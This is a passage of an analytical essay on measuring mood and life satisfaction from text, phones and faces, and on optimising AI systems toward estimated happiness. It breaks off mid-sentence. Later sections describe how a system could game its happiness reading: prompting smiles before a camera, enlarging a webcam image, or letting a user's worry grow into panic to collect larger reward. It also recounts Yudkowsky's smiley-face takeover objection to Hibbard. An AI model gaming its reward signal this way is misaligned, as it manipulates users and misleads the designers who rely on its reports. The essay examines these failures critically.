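An early attempt was Facebook's "Gross National Happiness" index, which counted positive and negative words in millions of status updates a day. It looked plausible because it followed a weekly cycle and rose on national holidays. *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?* (Wang, Kosinski and colleagues, 2014) compared the index by day, week, month, quarter and half-year with scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which an average of 34 Facebook users a day completed for a year. The correlation was slightly negative and not statistically significant.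 Average life satisfaction was somewhat higher when status updates contained more negative words. The researchers concluded that the index was not a valid measure of mood or wellbeing, though it might play some part in how people regulate their moods.

Their conclusion about wellbeing is reasonable, but the one about mood goes too far. Life satisfaction barely changes between weekdays and weekends, as Kahneman and Deaton had found, so a good index of daily mood could fail this test. The samples were also small. If individual scores on the scale have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, the average of 34 people will vary by more than a point from day to day by chance alone. Averaging over longer periods reduces this noise but leaves few data points to compare, since a year has only four quarters.

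*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets that could be assigned to a place with 1.73 million answers to Gallup's surveys, across 1,208 American counties. Some of its methods counted words from a fixed list, while others used machine learning to find which patterns of language went with positive feeling or with high ratings on Cantril's ladder.

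Counting words gave misleading estimates of wellbeing. Counties that used more of the positive words on LIWC, a popular word list, had lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.21. For another list, the correlation was −0.27. Much of the error came from a few very common words. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC counted, and people in less satisfied counties used them more. "Lol" can signal irony, flirting or sympathy as well as amusement. Some "negative" words, such as "frustrating" and "dangerous", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them. When the researchers removed three words from LIWC, its correlation with county happiness changed from −0.13 to 0.13.

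Trained models did better, and the best, which learned directly from the Gallup results, reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 with the survey measures they were built to predict. However, a county's life satisfaction correlated at 0.59 with its income and education, and most of the links between language and wellbeing weakened considerably when Jaidka and colleagues controlled for these. So the models were partly detecting which counties were rich. Jaidka and colleagues also tested models built on tweets from 2012 and 2013 against surveys from 2015 and 2016, and performance dropped only a little. The models did not go out of date quickly, but rich counties mostly stay rich, so a model could pass this test without detecting whether any county had become happier.

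Accuracy was much lower for individuals. Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same survey questions, LIWC's positive words correlated 0.04 with wellbeing, and the trained models' correlations were all below 0.25. A county estimate might be useful to a city government, but an estimate based on the widower's messages to his daughter would be of very little use to him, and even less if he usually ended them with "love".

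### Phones and the naive guess

A phone also records how its owner behaves. MoodScope, a smartphone system that its developers described in 2013, estimated daily mood from calls, messages, app use, web browsing and location, without examining what anyone had written or said. The developers reported 93% accuracy after two months of training on each user's habits. A few years later, Asselbergs and colleagues repeated the exercise with Dutch students and found that their models did no better than naive guesses based only on each person's earlier mood ratings.

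A program can easily reach high accuracy when moods are steady. Suppose the widower rates his mood from 1 to 5 every evening for a month, and answers 3 on 24 of the 30 evenings. A program that always predicts 3 is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong on the six evenings when his rating changed, which are the only evenings when an estimate would have been useful to him.

Pooling many users hides this failure even better. Write person $i$'s mood on day $t$ as

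$$y_{it}=\mu_i+d_{it},$$

where $\mu_i$ is that person's usual level and $d_{it}$ is how far the day departs from it. Now imagine software that learns each person's usual level and repeats it every day. Its estimates correlate with people's actual moods at

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)+\operatorname{Var}(d_{it})}}.$$

If software always estimates that a user is at their usual mood, its estimates can still correlate strongly with daily mood ratings pooled across users. When usual levels have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across users and daily departures from them have one of 1 point, the correlation is 0.83. A company could publish that figure, and most readers would wrongly assume that the software could tell a user's good days from bad ones.

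Phone habits are distinctive, so a model trained on some of a person's days can recognise the same person in the test data and predict their usual mood, even if nobody designed it to. Testing the model on people it was not trained on prevents this, but doesn't show that the model can follow changes in a person's mood. It may still rely on stable differences between people, for instance that those who rarely leave home tend to be less happy. Checking whether it follows change requires subtracting each person's average from both the estimates and the self-reports, then seeing whether what remains still correlates.

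Reisenzein and colleagues found that amusement and smiling correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 within one person over time, but mostly at 0.3 to 0.6 when studies compared different people's overall amusement and smiling. An expressive person smiles more than a reserved person who is equally amused. A system could therefore track one user's amusement fairly well and still be wrong about which of two users was more amused.

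An assistant that responds to a user's mood needs to track changes in that person accurately, while a health service deciding which patients to call first needs to compare different people accurately. A single overall accuracy figure does not show which of these a product can do.

### From mood to life satisfaction

Suppose a device did follow momentary mood almost perfectly. It might still fail to measure how satisfied people are with their lives. If the estimate correlates $a$ with mood, and mood correlates $b$ with life satisfaction, then the correlation between the estimate and life satisfaction can lie anywhere in the range

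$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With $b=0.3$, about the upper limit in Kahneman and Deaton's data, and an excellent device ($a=0.9$), the device's correlation with life satisfaction could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.69. The likeliest value is 0.27, assuming the device's errors are unrelated to life satisfaction. So the device would probably be a weak guide to life satisfaction, and its accuracy on mood does not guarantee a positive correlation.

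Averaging the widower's mood over several months would produce a steadier number, but it would still be an estimate of his mood. A company that wants to claim it can measure life satisfaction has to collect life satisfaction ratings and test its estimates against them.

### Adding context

Barrett and colleagues argue that the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on the situation, which older software mostly had no information about. A scowl may mean anger or just concentration. Gratch gives the example of a game in which two players can cooperate or exploit each other. If one player smiles after exploiting the other, the smile suggests that he will do it again, whereas a guilty look suggests that it was an accident. Software that measured only the mouth would not distinguish that smile from a smile in any other situation.

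Feelings can also be inferred from context, without any expression. According to appraisal theory, which Gratch describes as one of the most widely accepted accounts of what causes emotion, people's emotions arise from how events affect their goals. Bad circumstances tend to produce fear if they seem uncontrollable and anger if they seem controllable. Researchers built programs on this principle long before chatbots were common, but they had to describe each situation in a formal code.

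Language models can process such descriptions in ordinary words, and multimodal models can combine them with voice and facial expression. This should help in inferring how someone feels. For example, if the assistant has been told that the widower's daughter just cancelled dinner, it has good reason to give less weight to his cheerful tone.

But a model that relies on context may predict only how people *usually* feel in a situation. Given that a man lost his wife six weeks ago, it will predict that he is sad, and on most evenings it will be right. It will make the same prediction on an evening when he is unexpectedly at peace or much worse than usual. The phone models fail in the same way, except that they predict the user's own average mood instead of the typical mourner's.

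The test that exposed this problem in phone-based models works just as well for the newest models. A developer can ask a sample of users how they feel at random moments, then check whether the model predicts each person's departures from their own average better than that person's previous answer does.

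## Whether to aim for as much positive feeling as possible

Even if the widower's assistant could tell from minute to minute exactly how pleasant his feelings were, it would still need a target. The obvious one is to make his feelings as pleasant as possible, but there are at least three alternatives, and the assistant would treat him quite differently depending on which it used.

### Four shapes of target

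Let $v$ be a user's valence on a scale from −5 to +5, and let $S$ be the score that the system tries to make as large as possible. The simplest target is a maximum:

$$S=v.$$

More pleasure always counts as an improvement, and the system never has a reason to stop.

A threshold target sets a level $\theta$ that counts as enough:

$$S=\min(v,\theta).$$

Improvements below $\theta$ count in full, and further pleasure above it adds nothing.

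A range target tries to keep people within a margin $w$ of their own baseline $b$:

$$S=-\max\big(0,\;|v-b|-w\big).$$

The score falls when the user leaves the range in either direction, so unusual elation lowers it as much as unusual gloom does.

A fit target compares people's feelings with their situation. It has to track separate emotions, because grief and anger can be equally unpleasant but suit different events. If $e_k$ is how strongly someone feels emotion $k$, and $f_k(s)$ is how strongly the situation $s$ calls for it, then

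$$S=-\sum_k\big|e_k-f_k(s)\big|.$$

One user is reading contentedly at +2, her normal level. Another, the widower, is at −3, though his baseline was +1 before his wife died. The third, a nurse whose baseline is also +1, is at −2 because she has just learned that her hospital underpays its night cleaners. The table assumes a threshold of +1 and a margin of one point.

| Target | Contented reader | Grieving widower | Angry nurse |
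|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Interrupts her with something more exciting | Cheers him up by whatever works | Soothes or distracts her |
| Threshold | Leaves her alone | Cheers him up until he reaches +1 | Soothes her until she reaches +1 |
| Range | Leaves her alone, but would calm her if she became elated | Brings him back up to 0 | Brings her back up to 0 |
| Fit | Leaves her alone | Leaves his grief alone unless it is out of proportion | Leaves her anger alone while it is justified |

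Keeping positive feeling above a threshold, or within a person's usual range, improves on maximizing it mainly for someone who is quietly reading. With either target, the system still treats grief and anger as faults to correct. The range also fails people who have been depressed for years, because their baseline is low and the system would treat their misery as normal. Maximizing has a different defect when a system serves many users. A one-point gain for the person reading counts as much as a one-point gain for a grieving widower, so the system will concentrate on whoever is easiest to please.

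Oddly, a system that strictly followed the fit formula would also remind the widower of his wife if he had an unexpectedly peaceful evening. A more sensible version would neither remove fitting emotions nor try to produce them.

### When happiness is too intense or badly timed

In *A Dark Side of Happiness?*, Gruber, Mauss and Tamir (2011) accept that happiness is usually beneficial, but review evidence that it sometimes does harm. They use "happiness" to mean the presence of pleasant emotion and the absence of unpleasant emotion.

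Gruber and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that moderate positive emotion made people more creative but intense positive emotion did not. Another study found a higher risk of death among people whose parents and teachers had rated them as very cheerful. The most worrying evidence comes from people with a history of mania, a condition of persistently elevated mood that can lead to impulsive acts such as giving away one's savings. Among them, stronger positive emotion predicts more severe symptoms and more relapses. A system that maximised valence would treat the start of a manic episode as a success. However, Gruber and colleagues say it is still unclear whether mania is an extreme form of ordinary happiness, so this evidence may not apply to healthy users who are very happy.

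Happiness can also come at the wrong time. Fearful people notice threats faster than cheerful ones. In experiments, people tried to feel angrier before tasks that involved confrontation, and angry participants did better at those tasks than happy ones. Participants in a good mood produced less persuasive arguments, and were more likely to judge a suspect guilty if he belonged to a stereotyped group. (Gruber and colleagues note that good moods do not always make people think less carefully.)

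Unpleasant emotions also affect other people. High-status negotiators win larger concessions when they show anger, and a sad expression signals that someone needs help. If the assistant cheers up the widower just before his daughter phones, she may think he is coping and put off her visit.

These findings count against a system that scores each minute or each conversation separately. A hedonist who includes later harms in the total could accept all of the findings and still want to maximise positive feeling.

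### Trying too hard to be happy

In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* (2011), Mauss, Tamir and colleagues tested whether caring a great deal about happiness can make people less happy. They reasoned that people judge themselves by their goals. A student who is disappointed with her marks can still improve them, but if she is disappointed with how happy she feels, the disappointment itself makes her less happy.

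Researchers told 69 American women that they were taking part in a study of television. Half of the women read a fake newspaper article claiming that happier people are more successful, healthy and popular. The others read one that made the same claims about people who make accurate judgments. Each woman then watched a two-minute film of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a husband coming home to an empty house after his wife's sudden death.

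Among the women who saw the skater, those who had read about happiness reported a lower ratio of positive to negative emotion. They also liked a pair of abstract shapes less, and the researchers used this liking as an indirect measure of mood. Their disappointment with their own feelings averaged 3.1 on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.7 in the other group, and this difference statistically accounted for the effect on reported emotion. Among those who saw the sad film, the passage made no significant difference, presumably because they didn't blame themselves for not feeling happy while watching a film about bereavement.

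Only 35 women in the experiment saw the happy film, and the difference between their two groups was about 0.8 of a standard deviation. Effects this large in samples this small often turn out to be exaggerated. The researchers also measured disappointment at the same time as mood, so they could not establish which caused the other.

Most later studies have used a questionnaire from the same paper instead of repeating the experiment. In a survey of 59 women, Mauss and colleagues found that those who valued happiness more were less satisfied with their lives and had more symptoms of depression, but only if they had been under little stress. *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, a 2021 replication, supported the general link between valuing happiness and lower wellbeing. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* replicated it only partly. Among Spanish women,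 valuing happiness was associated with more negative affect but was not significantly related to the other two measures of wellbeing.

Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, offer a good explanation for the mixed results. Using five samples totalling 1,815 people, they showed that the questionnaire had combined two attitudes. People who aspire to happiness regard it as very important, while people who are concerned about happiness judge how happy they are and worry that something is wrong. Concern was associated with lower wellbeing at the time and six months later, even after the researchers controlled for a general tendency to worry. Aspiring had no reliable relationship with wellbeing. They also dropped a statement about wanting to be happier than one usually is, because unhappy people will agree with it whatever they value. That statement may have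 produced part of the original correlation.

These studies concern people's attitudes to their own happiness, so they do not show that a machine would fail if it pursued happiness on someone's behalf. A music player can pick better songs without making anyone think about their mood. An app is more likely to make users concerned about their happiness if it displays a daily happiness score or asks after each conversation whether they feel better. The research synthesis *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?* goes too far in claiming that the scientific literature has discarded most doubts about pursuing happiness, given what Zerwas and colleagues found about concern. But Gruber and colleagues agree that the pursuit can succeed, especially when people take up activities that tend to make them happy instead of working on the feeling directly.

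### Feeling the emotions one wants to feel

Another possibility is that people do best when they feel what they *want* to feel, whether or not it is pleasant. Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The secret to happiness*, tested this with 2,324 people in eight countries, including Brazil, Ghana, Israel and China. According to Psychology in Action's *Is Happiness Feeling What's "Right"?*, participants rated how often they wanted to feel each of 18 emotions, including love, relaxation and anger, and then how often they actually felt it, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time).

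*The secret to happiness* reports that people whose emotions were closer to the ones they wanted tended to be happier, even if they wanted to feel pleasant emotions less, or unpleasant ones more, than they did. This is evidence against treating pleasantness as the only thing that matters to wellbeing. However, the survey was correlational, so it does not show that matching people's emotions to their wishes makes them happier. People who are happy for other reasons may be content with whatever they feel. For the many people who want to feel better than they do, cheering them up also brings their emotions closer to the ones they want.

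A system could adopt this idea by replacing $f_k(s)$ in the fit formula with $d_k$, the strength of emotion that the user wants. This is more practical because users can say what they want. But a severely depressed user may not want to feel better, and whether users should always have the final say is a separate question.

The feelings people want, which the psychologist Jeanne Tsai calls *ideal affect*, also vary between cultures. Gruber and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Tsai and two colleagues compared European Americans with people of Chinese background. Those of Chinese background valued calm pleasant states, such as contentment, more than excited ones. For them, a gap between the calm they wanted and the calm they felt was associated with symptoms of depression, but a similar gap in excitement was not. The reverse was true of European Americans.

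Valence alone does not distinguish excitement from calm. If lively music and enthusiastic replies raised valence fastest, a system designed to maximize valence would supply them to everyone, including users who wanted peace and quiet. It would also need a measure of arousal and some idea of how much arousal each user wanted.

Cultures also differ in how much they value emotions that connect people and emotions that set them apart. Gruber and colleagues report that Japanese culture tends to value friendly feelings and guilt, while American culture tends to value pride and anger. Emotions that connect people also predict wellbeing more strongly in Japan than in the United States.

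However, a designer should not simply set the target by nationality. Neighbours often have different values, and Tamir, Cieciuch and colleagues propose in *Desired emotions across cultures* that people want emotions consistent with their values. *Feeling right is feeling good* measures emotional fit by comparing a person's pattern of emotions with the average pattern in their culture. This measure may be useful in research, but it would be a bad target for a machine. If everyone else at the hospital had accepted the cleaners' low pay, the nurse's anger would count as a poor fit, and the system would steer her towards accepting it too.

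### Can grief or anger be correct?

One can also judge an emotion by whether it matches the facts. Steinert and Dennis explain that emotions are about something and represent it in a certain way. Anger represents an act as a wrong, and grief represents an event as the loss of someone or something dear. An emotion can therefore be mistaken, much as a belief can. The nurse's anger is what philosophers call *fitting* if she read the payslips correctly, and mistaken if she misread them.

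A fitting emotion is not always useful. A job applicant's fear may fit the situation, because a great deal depends on the interview, but still make her stammer. Steinert and Dennis defend unpleasant emotions largely by pointing to their uses. Dissatisfaction can lead people to reassess their lives, guilt can improve their conduct, and strong feelings hold their attention on what they care about long enough to understand it. A hedonist can accept all of this, so it takes a different argument to show that losing a fitting emotion is bad in itself.

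A hypothetical pill could end the widower's grief on the morning after the funeral. He would still remember his wife, know that she was dead and behave exactly as he would have without the pill, but he would feel as cheerful as he did a month before. Many people would probably refuse this pill, and would be hurt to learn that their spouse planned to take it. One explanation is that grief is part of loving someone who has died. If he knows that she is gone and does not mind, he no longer values her as he did. Similarly, a system that soothed the nurse might leave her still believing that the hospital was cheating the cleaners, but no longer caring. Both would lack a feeling that fits what they know, although neither would have a false belief, unlike someone in the experience machine.

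The hedonist replies that whether an emotion fits the situation matters only because of its effects. Fitting fear keeps people safe, fitting anger gets wrongs put right, and grief brings the bereaved comfort from others. We dislike the pill because, in real life, a man who felt nothing after his wife's death would probably have loved her very little, and might find it hard to love anyone else. We are meant to ignore these effects when we judge the story, but they may still influence our intuitions. And if grief really achieved nothing, it would be strange to wish another bad night on a friend just so that his feelings fit his loss.

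This reply explains much of the reluctance, though perhaps not all of it. A widower could be certain that the pill had no side effects and still see taking it as a betrayal. This is compatible with hedonism about *wellbeing*, because grief may be something he owes to his wife, or good in itself, without making his own life go better. If so, the pill would remove something of value while leaving him better off.

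Anyone who adopts fit as a target has to decide how long an emotion continues to fit. The widower's wife will still be dead in ten years, yet hardly anyone thinks he should grieve then as he does now. The facts about his loss don't explain why his grief should fade, so $f_k(s)$ would need a separate rule for how fit changes over time.

For most products, designers can leave this dispute unresolved. A hedonist who counts later effects would also want the nurse to stay angry long enough to report the underpayment.

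### When relief is plainly the right goal

A patient with advanced cancer learns nothing new from her pain, so her doctor should relieve it without asking whether it fits her situation.

Severe depression is similar, although it can look like a judgement about the world. Steinert and Dennis describe depression as a mood, which is an appraisal of a person's whole environment rather than of a particular object. A depressed father may feel that his children would be better off without him. He is almost certainly wrong, so a fit target would also favour treatment. But treatment would be right even if his circumstances were bleak, because severe depression is terrible to live with and makes it harder to change anything.

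A threshold suits these cases best. The system would focus only on people who are suffering, and would not try to raise the mood of someone with mania any further. To protect ordinary grief and anger, a designer could set the threshold low, at −4 for example, so that the system leaves fitting emotions above it alone. The widower at −3 could then grieve without interference. The system would also need to detect whether he stayed at −3 for a year, since grief can turn into depression.

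Even when the goal is relief, fighting an unpleasant feeling may not be the best way to get it. Gruber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with panic disorder underwent a carbon dioxide test that can trigger panic. Participants who had been told to accept their feelings reported less anxiety than those told to suppress them and those in a control group.

*Examining the Structure of Negative Affect Regulation* (Puente-Martínez, Páez and colleagues, 2018) cites reviews of research on how people deal with unpleasant feelings in daily life. Accepting what has happened correlates 0.30 with the balance of positive over negative feeling, and suppressing the expression of emotion correlates −0.18 with it. Distraction, which the assistant's jokes provide, correlates 0.17 with positive feeling. These correlations are small and do not show causation, and they give no reason to think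 that jokes would help the widower more than accepting his sadness would.

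## Optimising an estimate of happiness

Once designers have chosen a target for people's feelings, they have to turn it into a formula a machine can use. Hume AI's promise to optimise for happiness and satisfaction required such a formula. The simplest option is to add up the machine's running estimates of how pleasant a person's feelings are and maximise the total.

### Policy, reward and discount

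The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step $t$ it takes an action, such as telling a joke, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training changes the policy so that the rewards add up to more. If the reward is the estimated valence $\hat v_t$, the best policy is

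$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\hat v_t\right].$$

$\mathbb E_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen under the policy $\pi$, since the same joke does not always get the same reaction. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step away counts $\gamma$ times as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts $\gamma^2$ times as much.

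Suppose the widower's assistant can either tell him jokes or persuade him to phone his daughter. The jokes bring his estimated valence to +3 tonight, but he then puts off the call and scores −1 on each of the next four evenings. The call is difficult and he scores −1 tonight, but he scores +1 on each of the next four evenings. With a discount factor of 0, only tonight counts, so the jokes total 3 and the call −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the call totals about 2.1 and the jokes about −0.1. The two totals are equal at a discount factor of about 0.74, and above that the call has the higher total.

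A high discount factor helps only if the later evenings are in the data. If the designers treat each conversation as a separate task, the sum stops when the widower says goodnight, and the assistant learns to tell jokes whatever the value of $\gamma$. The formula also contains only the estimate $\hat v_t$, not his true valence.

### Learning from faces

Researchers have built small systems that learn from people's expressions. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used viewers' facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws cats, crabs and other things stroke by stroke. The network makes each sketch from a list of 128 numbers. The researchers, including Rosalind Picard, who named affective computing, showed 334 sketches to 28 people while webcam software scored their expressions. A second network learned to predict the expressions from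 the 128 numbers, and a third learned to adjust the numbers to improve the predicted expressions.

The team ran a pilot study to decide which expressions counted as an improvement. Seven people rated 30 sketches, and their ratings correlated positively with expressions of contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55) and negatively with expressions of concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41).

The tuned model drew cats with larger, smiling faces. In a double-blind test with 76 people, its sketches produced more amusement and less sadness than the original model's, but the differences in contentment and concentration were not statistically significant. Another 79 people compared sketches in pairs and preferred the tuned model's about 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770). This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it measures whether people liked the sketches without relying on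 the expressions the model had learned to produce.

Facial expressions were a noisy measure of what viewers thought of the sketches. People also smiled at the idea of a machine drawing and at their own faces on the screen, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. These smiles did little harm because the model could change only the sketch. If it had also controlled the web page, it could have raised its score by enlarging the viewer's webcam image.

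Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger experiment at a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 taught a program to play a version of Super Mario. They pressed one key to approve of its moves and another to disapprove. The discount factor was 0, so the program chose whichever move it expected the trainer to approve of immediately. Cameras filmed the trainers, and a neural network learned to tell from two seconds of video which key someone had pressed. It was right 66% of the time in the control group, compared with about 50% for guessing. It was right 78% of the time in another group, where the researchers told people that their expressions would also train the program and showed them a leaderboard of their friends' and relatives' scores.

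During the experiment, the program learned only from the key presses. The researchers later replaced these with the network's guesses in a simulation. For three of the four groups, the program learned only slightly better than it did from random feedback. For the group with the most readable faces, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when it learned from the real key presses, counted as plus or minus one. Those faces were more readable partly because people exaggerated their expressions when they knew a machine would use them, so the 78% partly measures how well people can signal on purpose.

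In a third experiment, described in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, but nobody told them that a program would learn from their faces, so they had no reason to perform for it. A neural network learned to infer from their expressions and head movements which of the three rewards the taxi had just received.

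Ten new people then watched a taxi that used their live reactions to work out what was worth points. In nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a taxi that drove at random, and in seven it ended up giving the highest probability to rewards that lead to the best possible driving. Driving at random is a low standard and ten sessions are few, so the result is promising but preliminary. The network also transferred to a different task, in which a robot sorted rubbish. When Cui and colleagues pooled viewers' reactions to eight recordings of the robot, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.70 with the robot's actual scores.

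The taxi and the sketching model used faces in different ways. For the taxi, a face was evidence about something else, namely which events people wanted. Once the program had inferred that they disliked crashes, it could avoid crashes whether or not anyone smiled. The sketching model had no goal beyond the predicted expressions. A system that maximises estimated valence is like the sketching model, and this makes it much easier for its score to rise without any benefit to the person. (People can also exploit a program like the taxi's. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows it is learning from them might fake reactions to control it.)

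### A reward with several levels

Yin and colleagues want a reward that protects long-term wellbeing from short-term pleasure. They suggest that a system should score how well it helps a person satisfy a hierarchy of concerns, from immediate bodily needs to curiosity and self-fulfilment, and give each level its own weight. One can write the idea as

$$R=\sum_i w_i(a)\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is how far the person has satisfied the concerns at level $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that level, and $a$ is the person's arousal. Concerns that lead to lasting satisfaction would normally have the largest weights. When someone is highly aroused and distressed, the weights would shift towards whatever is troubling them at that moment. If the widower woke at three in the morning in a panic, the assistant would calm him down. On an ordinary evening it would encourage him to go back to his choir.

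This is an improvement on adding up valence, because the excited gambler would no longer count as a success. But Yin and colleagues give no numbers for the weights and report no experiment. The weights determine how experiences such as panic and choir practice trade off against each other, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that such ratios are what wellbeing data support least well. Yin and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether lasting, profound experiences do more for long-term wellbeing.

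Changing the weights with arousal also creates a loophole. Suppose the system is rewarded for relieving a concern, with a weight of 1 for a mild worry and 3 for a panic. It then gets three times the reward if it lets the worry grow into a panic before relieving it. The designers could close this loophole by subtracting reward for as long as the distress lasts. Any formula that rewards relief needs a similar check.

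### The winner's estimate is too high

A system can also go wrong when its estimates are unbiased and it has no way to influence them. Let $B$ be the true benefit of an action and $E$ the error in measuring it, and suppose that the system sees only

$$X=B+E.$$

If $B$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.51. If the system compares 100 actions and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that estimate therefore averages $1.41\times2.51$, or about 3.55.

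The winner probably has a large benefit, but it probably also has a lucky error. Because benefit and error vary equally, each accounts for half of any given estimate on average:

$$\mathbb E[B\mid X=x]=\frac{x}{2}.$$

The winner's expected true benefit is therefore about 1.77. If the system's makers reported the estimate, they would claim twice the good they had done. The overstatement grows as the system searches more actions.

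| Actions compared | Expected estimate of the winner | Expected true benefit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Optimising is still worthwhile here. An action chosen at random has an expected benefit of 0, and even choosing the best of 100 actions with perfect knowledge would give only 2.51 on average. A worse estimate would reduce the gain: if its correlation with true benefit were only 0.30, about the correlation between facial expression and the intensity of an emotion, the action with the highest estimate would have an expected benefit of 0.75.

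The problem is worse if the system measures some actions less accurately than others. When the error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected benefit of an action with estimate $x$ is $x/(1+\sigma^2)$. Suppose a familiar activity has an estimate of 2 with $\sigma = 1$, while a new one has an estimate of 4 with $\sigma = 2$. The expected benefit is 1 for the familiar activity and 0.8 for the new one, but a system that ranks actions by their raw estimates will choose the new one. Designers can prevent this by shrinking each estimate according to how noisy it is.

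The calculation also depends on the bell curves, which make very large errors extremely rare. If instead one action in a thousand made the sensor read 20, whatever the person felt, about ten of the 10,000 actions would do so, and the system would almost certainly pick one of them. The expected benefit of its choice would then fall from 2.72 to 0, even though 99.9% of the readings would be as good as before.

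### When actions change the reading

The errors so far have been accidental, but a system that acts on people can also cause errors itself, because some actions raise the reading without benefiting the person. The widower's assistant might learn to ask for "a big smile" just before the camera takes a reading, or to save its best joke for that moment.

A simple model shows what can happen. Let the system divide one unit of effort between helping the person, which gets a share $h$, and raising the reading directly, which gets the rest. The true benefit is $h$, and the reading is

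$$X=h+k(1-h),$$

where $k$ is how far a unit of direct effort raises the reading. If $k$ is less than 1, helping is the cheapest way to get a high reading. The system puts all its effort into helping, and the reading and the benefit are both 1. If $k$ is greater than 1, the system puts no effort into helping. The reading is then $k$ and the benefit is 0, so the gap grows without limit as the system finds stronger ways to influence the reading.

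The change is also sudden. In a test at $k=0.9$, the reading would match the benefit perfectly, and the designers might reasonably conclude they had a good measure. At $k=1.1$, the same formula would produce no benefit. In practice, effort usually has diminishing returns, so a real system would probably mix helping with manipulation and change more gradually. If the manipulation harms people, the true benefit falls below 0.

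A scale that stops at +5 limits each reading but not the total of all readings, which the system can still raise by increasing hours of use or the number of people who smile at it. Better estimates reduce the accidental errors in the selection calculation, but they help with this problem only if they make the reading harder for the system to influence.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

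This problem was central to a long dispute about much more powerful machines. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, considered how to make machines safe when they are far more intelligent than people. He thought that laws for robots would always be ambiguous, and imagined a "super-intelligent lawyer" looking for loopholes in them. He wanted machines to feel unconditional love for all humans instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more intelligent machines, which would be "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy".

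Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself and warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wanted machines to act like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is most needed. He also wanted them to predict future happiness and to value health and wealth.

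Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that the plan would be fatal. A machine could satisfy such a goal, he argued, with a euphoric drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and the plan would seem to work until the machine had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that only a crude stimulus-response loop would behave like this. He expected an intelligent machine to learn a model of the world in which human happiness went with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness went with loneliness and drug addiction. As an example, he said that he loved hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

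The example supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Hibbard's. Hibbard cares about his wife, and her voice matters to him as evidence of how she is, so he would not want the tape. But the machine he proposed in 2001 would get its reward from the recognised signs of happiness, so a good enough recording would be as rewarding to it as his wife.

In a 2006 draft chapter on the risks of AI, Yudkowsky put the objection in its best-known form. If a powerful machine's reward came from a network that recognised smiles, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) protested that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor version of his idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognition that was better than a human's and would not be fooled by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*,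 Hibbard (2006) added that the objection contradicted itself, because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

There is no contradiction if the intelligence and the recognition belong to different parts of the machine. In the 2001 plan, relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then build what they have learned into a more intelligent machine. The intelligent part could distinguish a picture from a person while the older part kept issuing rewards for the picture. Hibbard had already improved this aspect of his plan in 2004, when he suggested that the machine should keep updating its recognition of happiness, with human agreement as the reward for getting it right.

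### What examples can teach

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered the complaint about poor implementation by asking how a machine would learn what a smile is. He retold a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They used 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and the network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. When the army tried the network, it did no better than chance. The photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

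The general point is that examples do not determine a concept. If there are $N$ possible pictures and someone has labelled $n$ of them, there are

$$2^{N-n}$$

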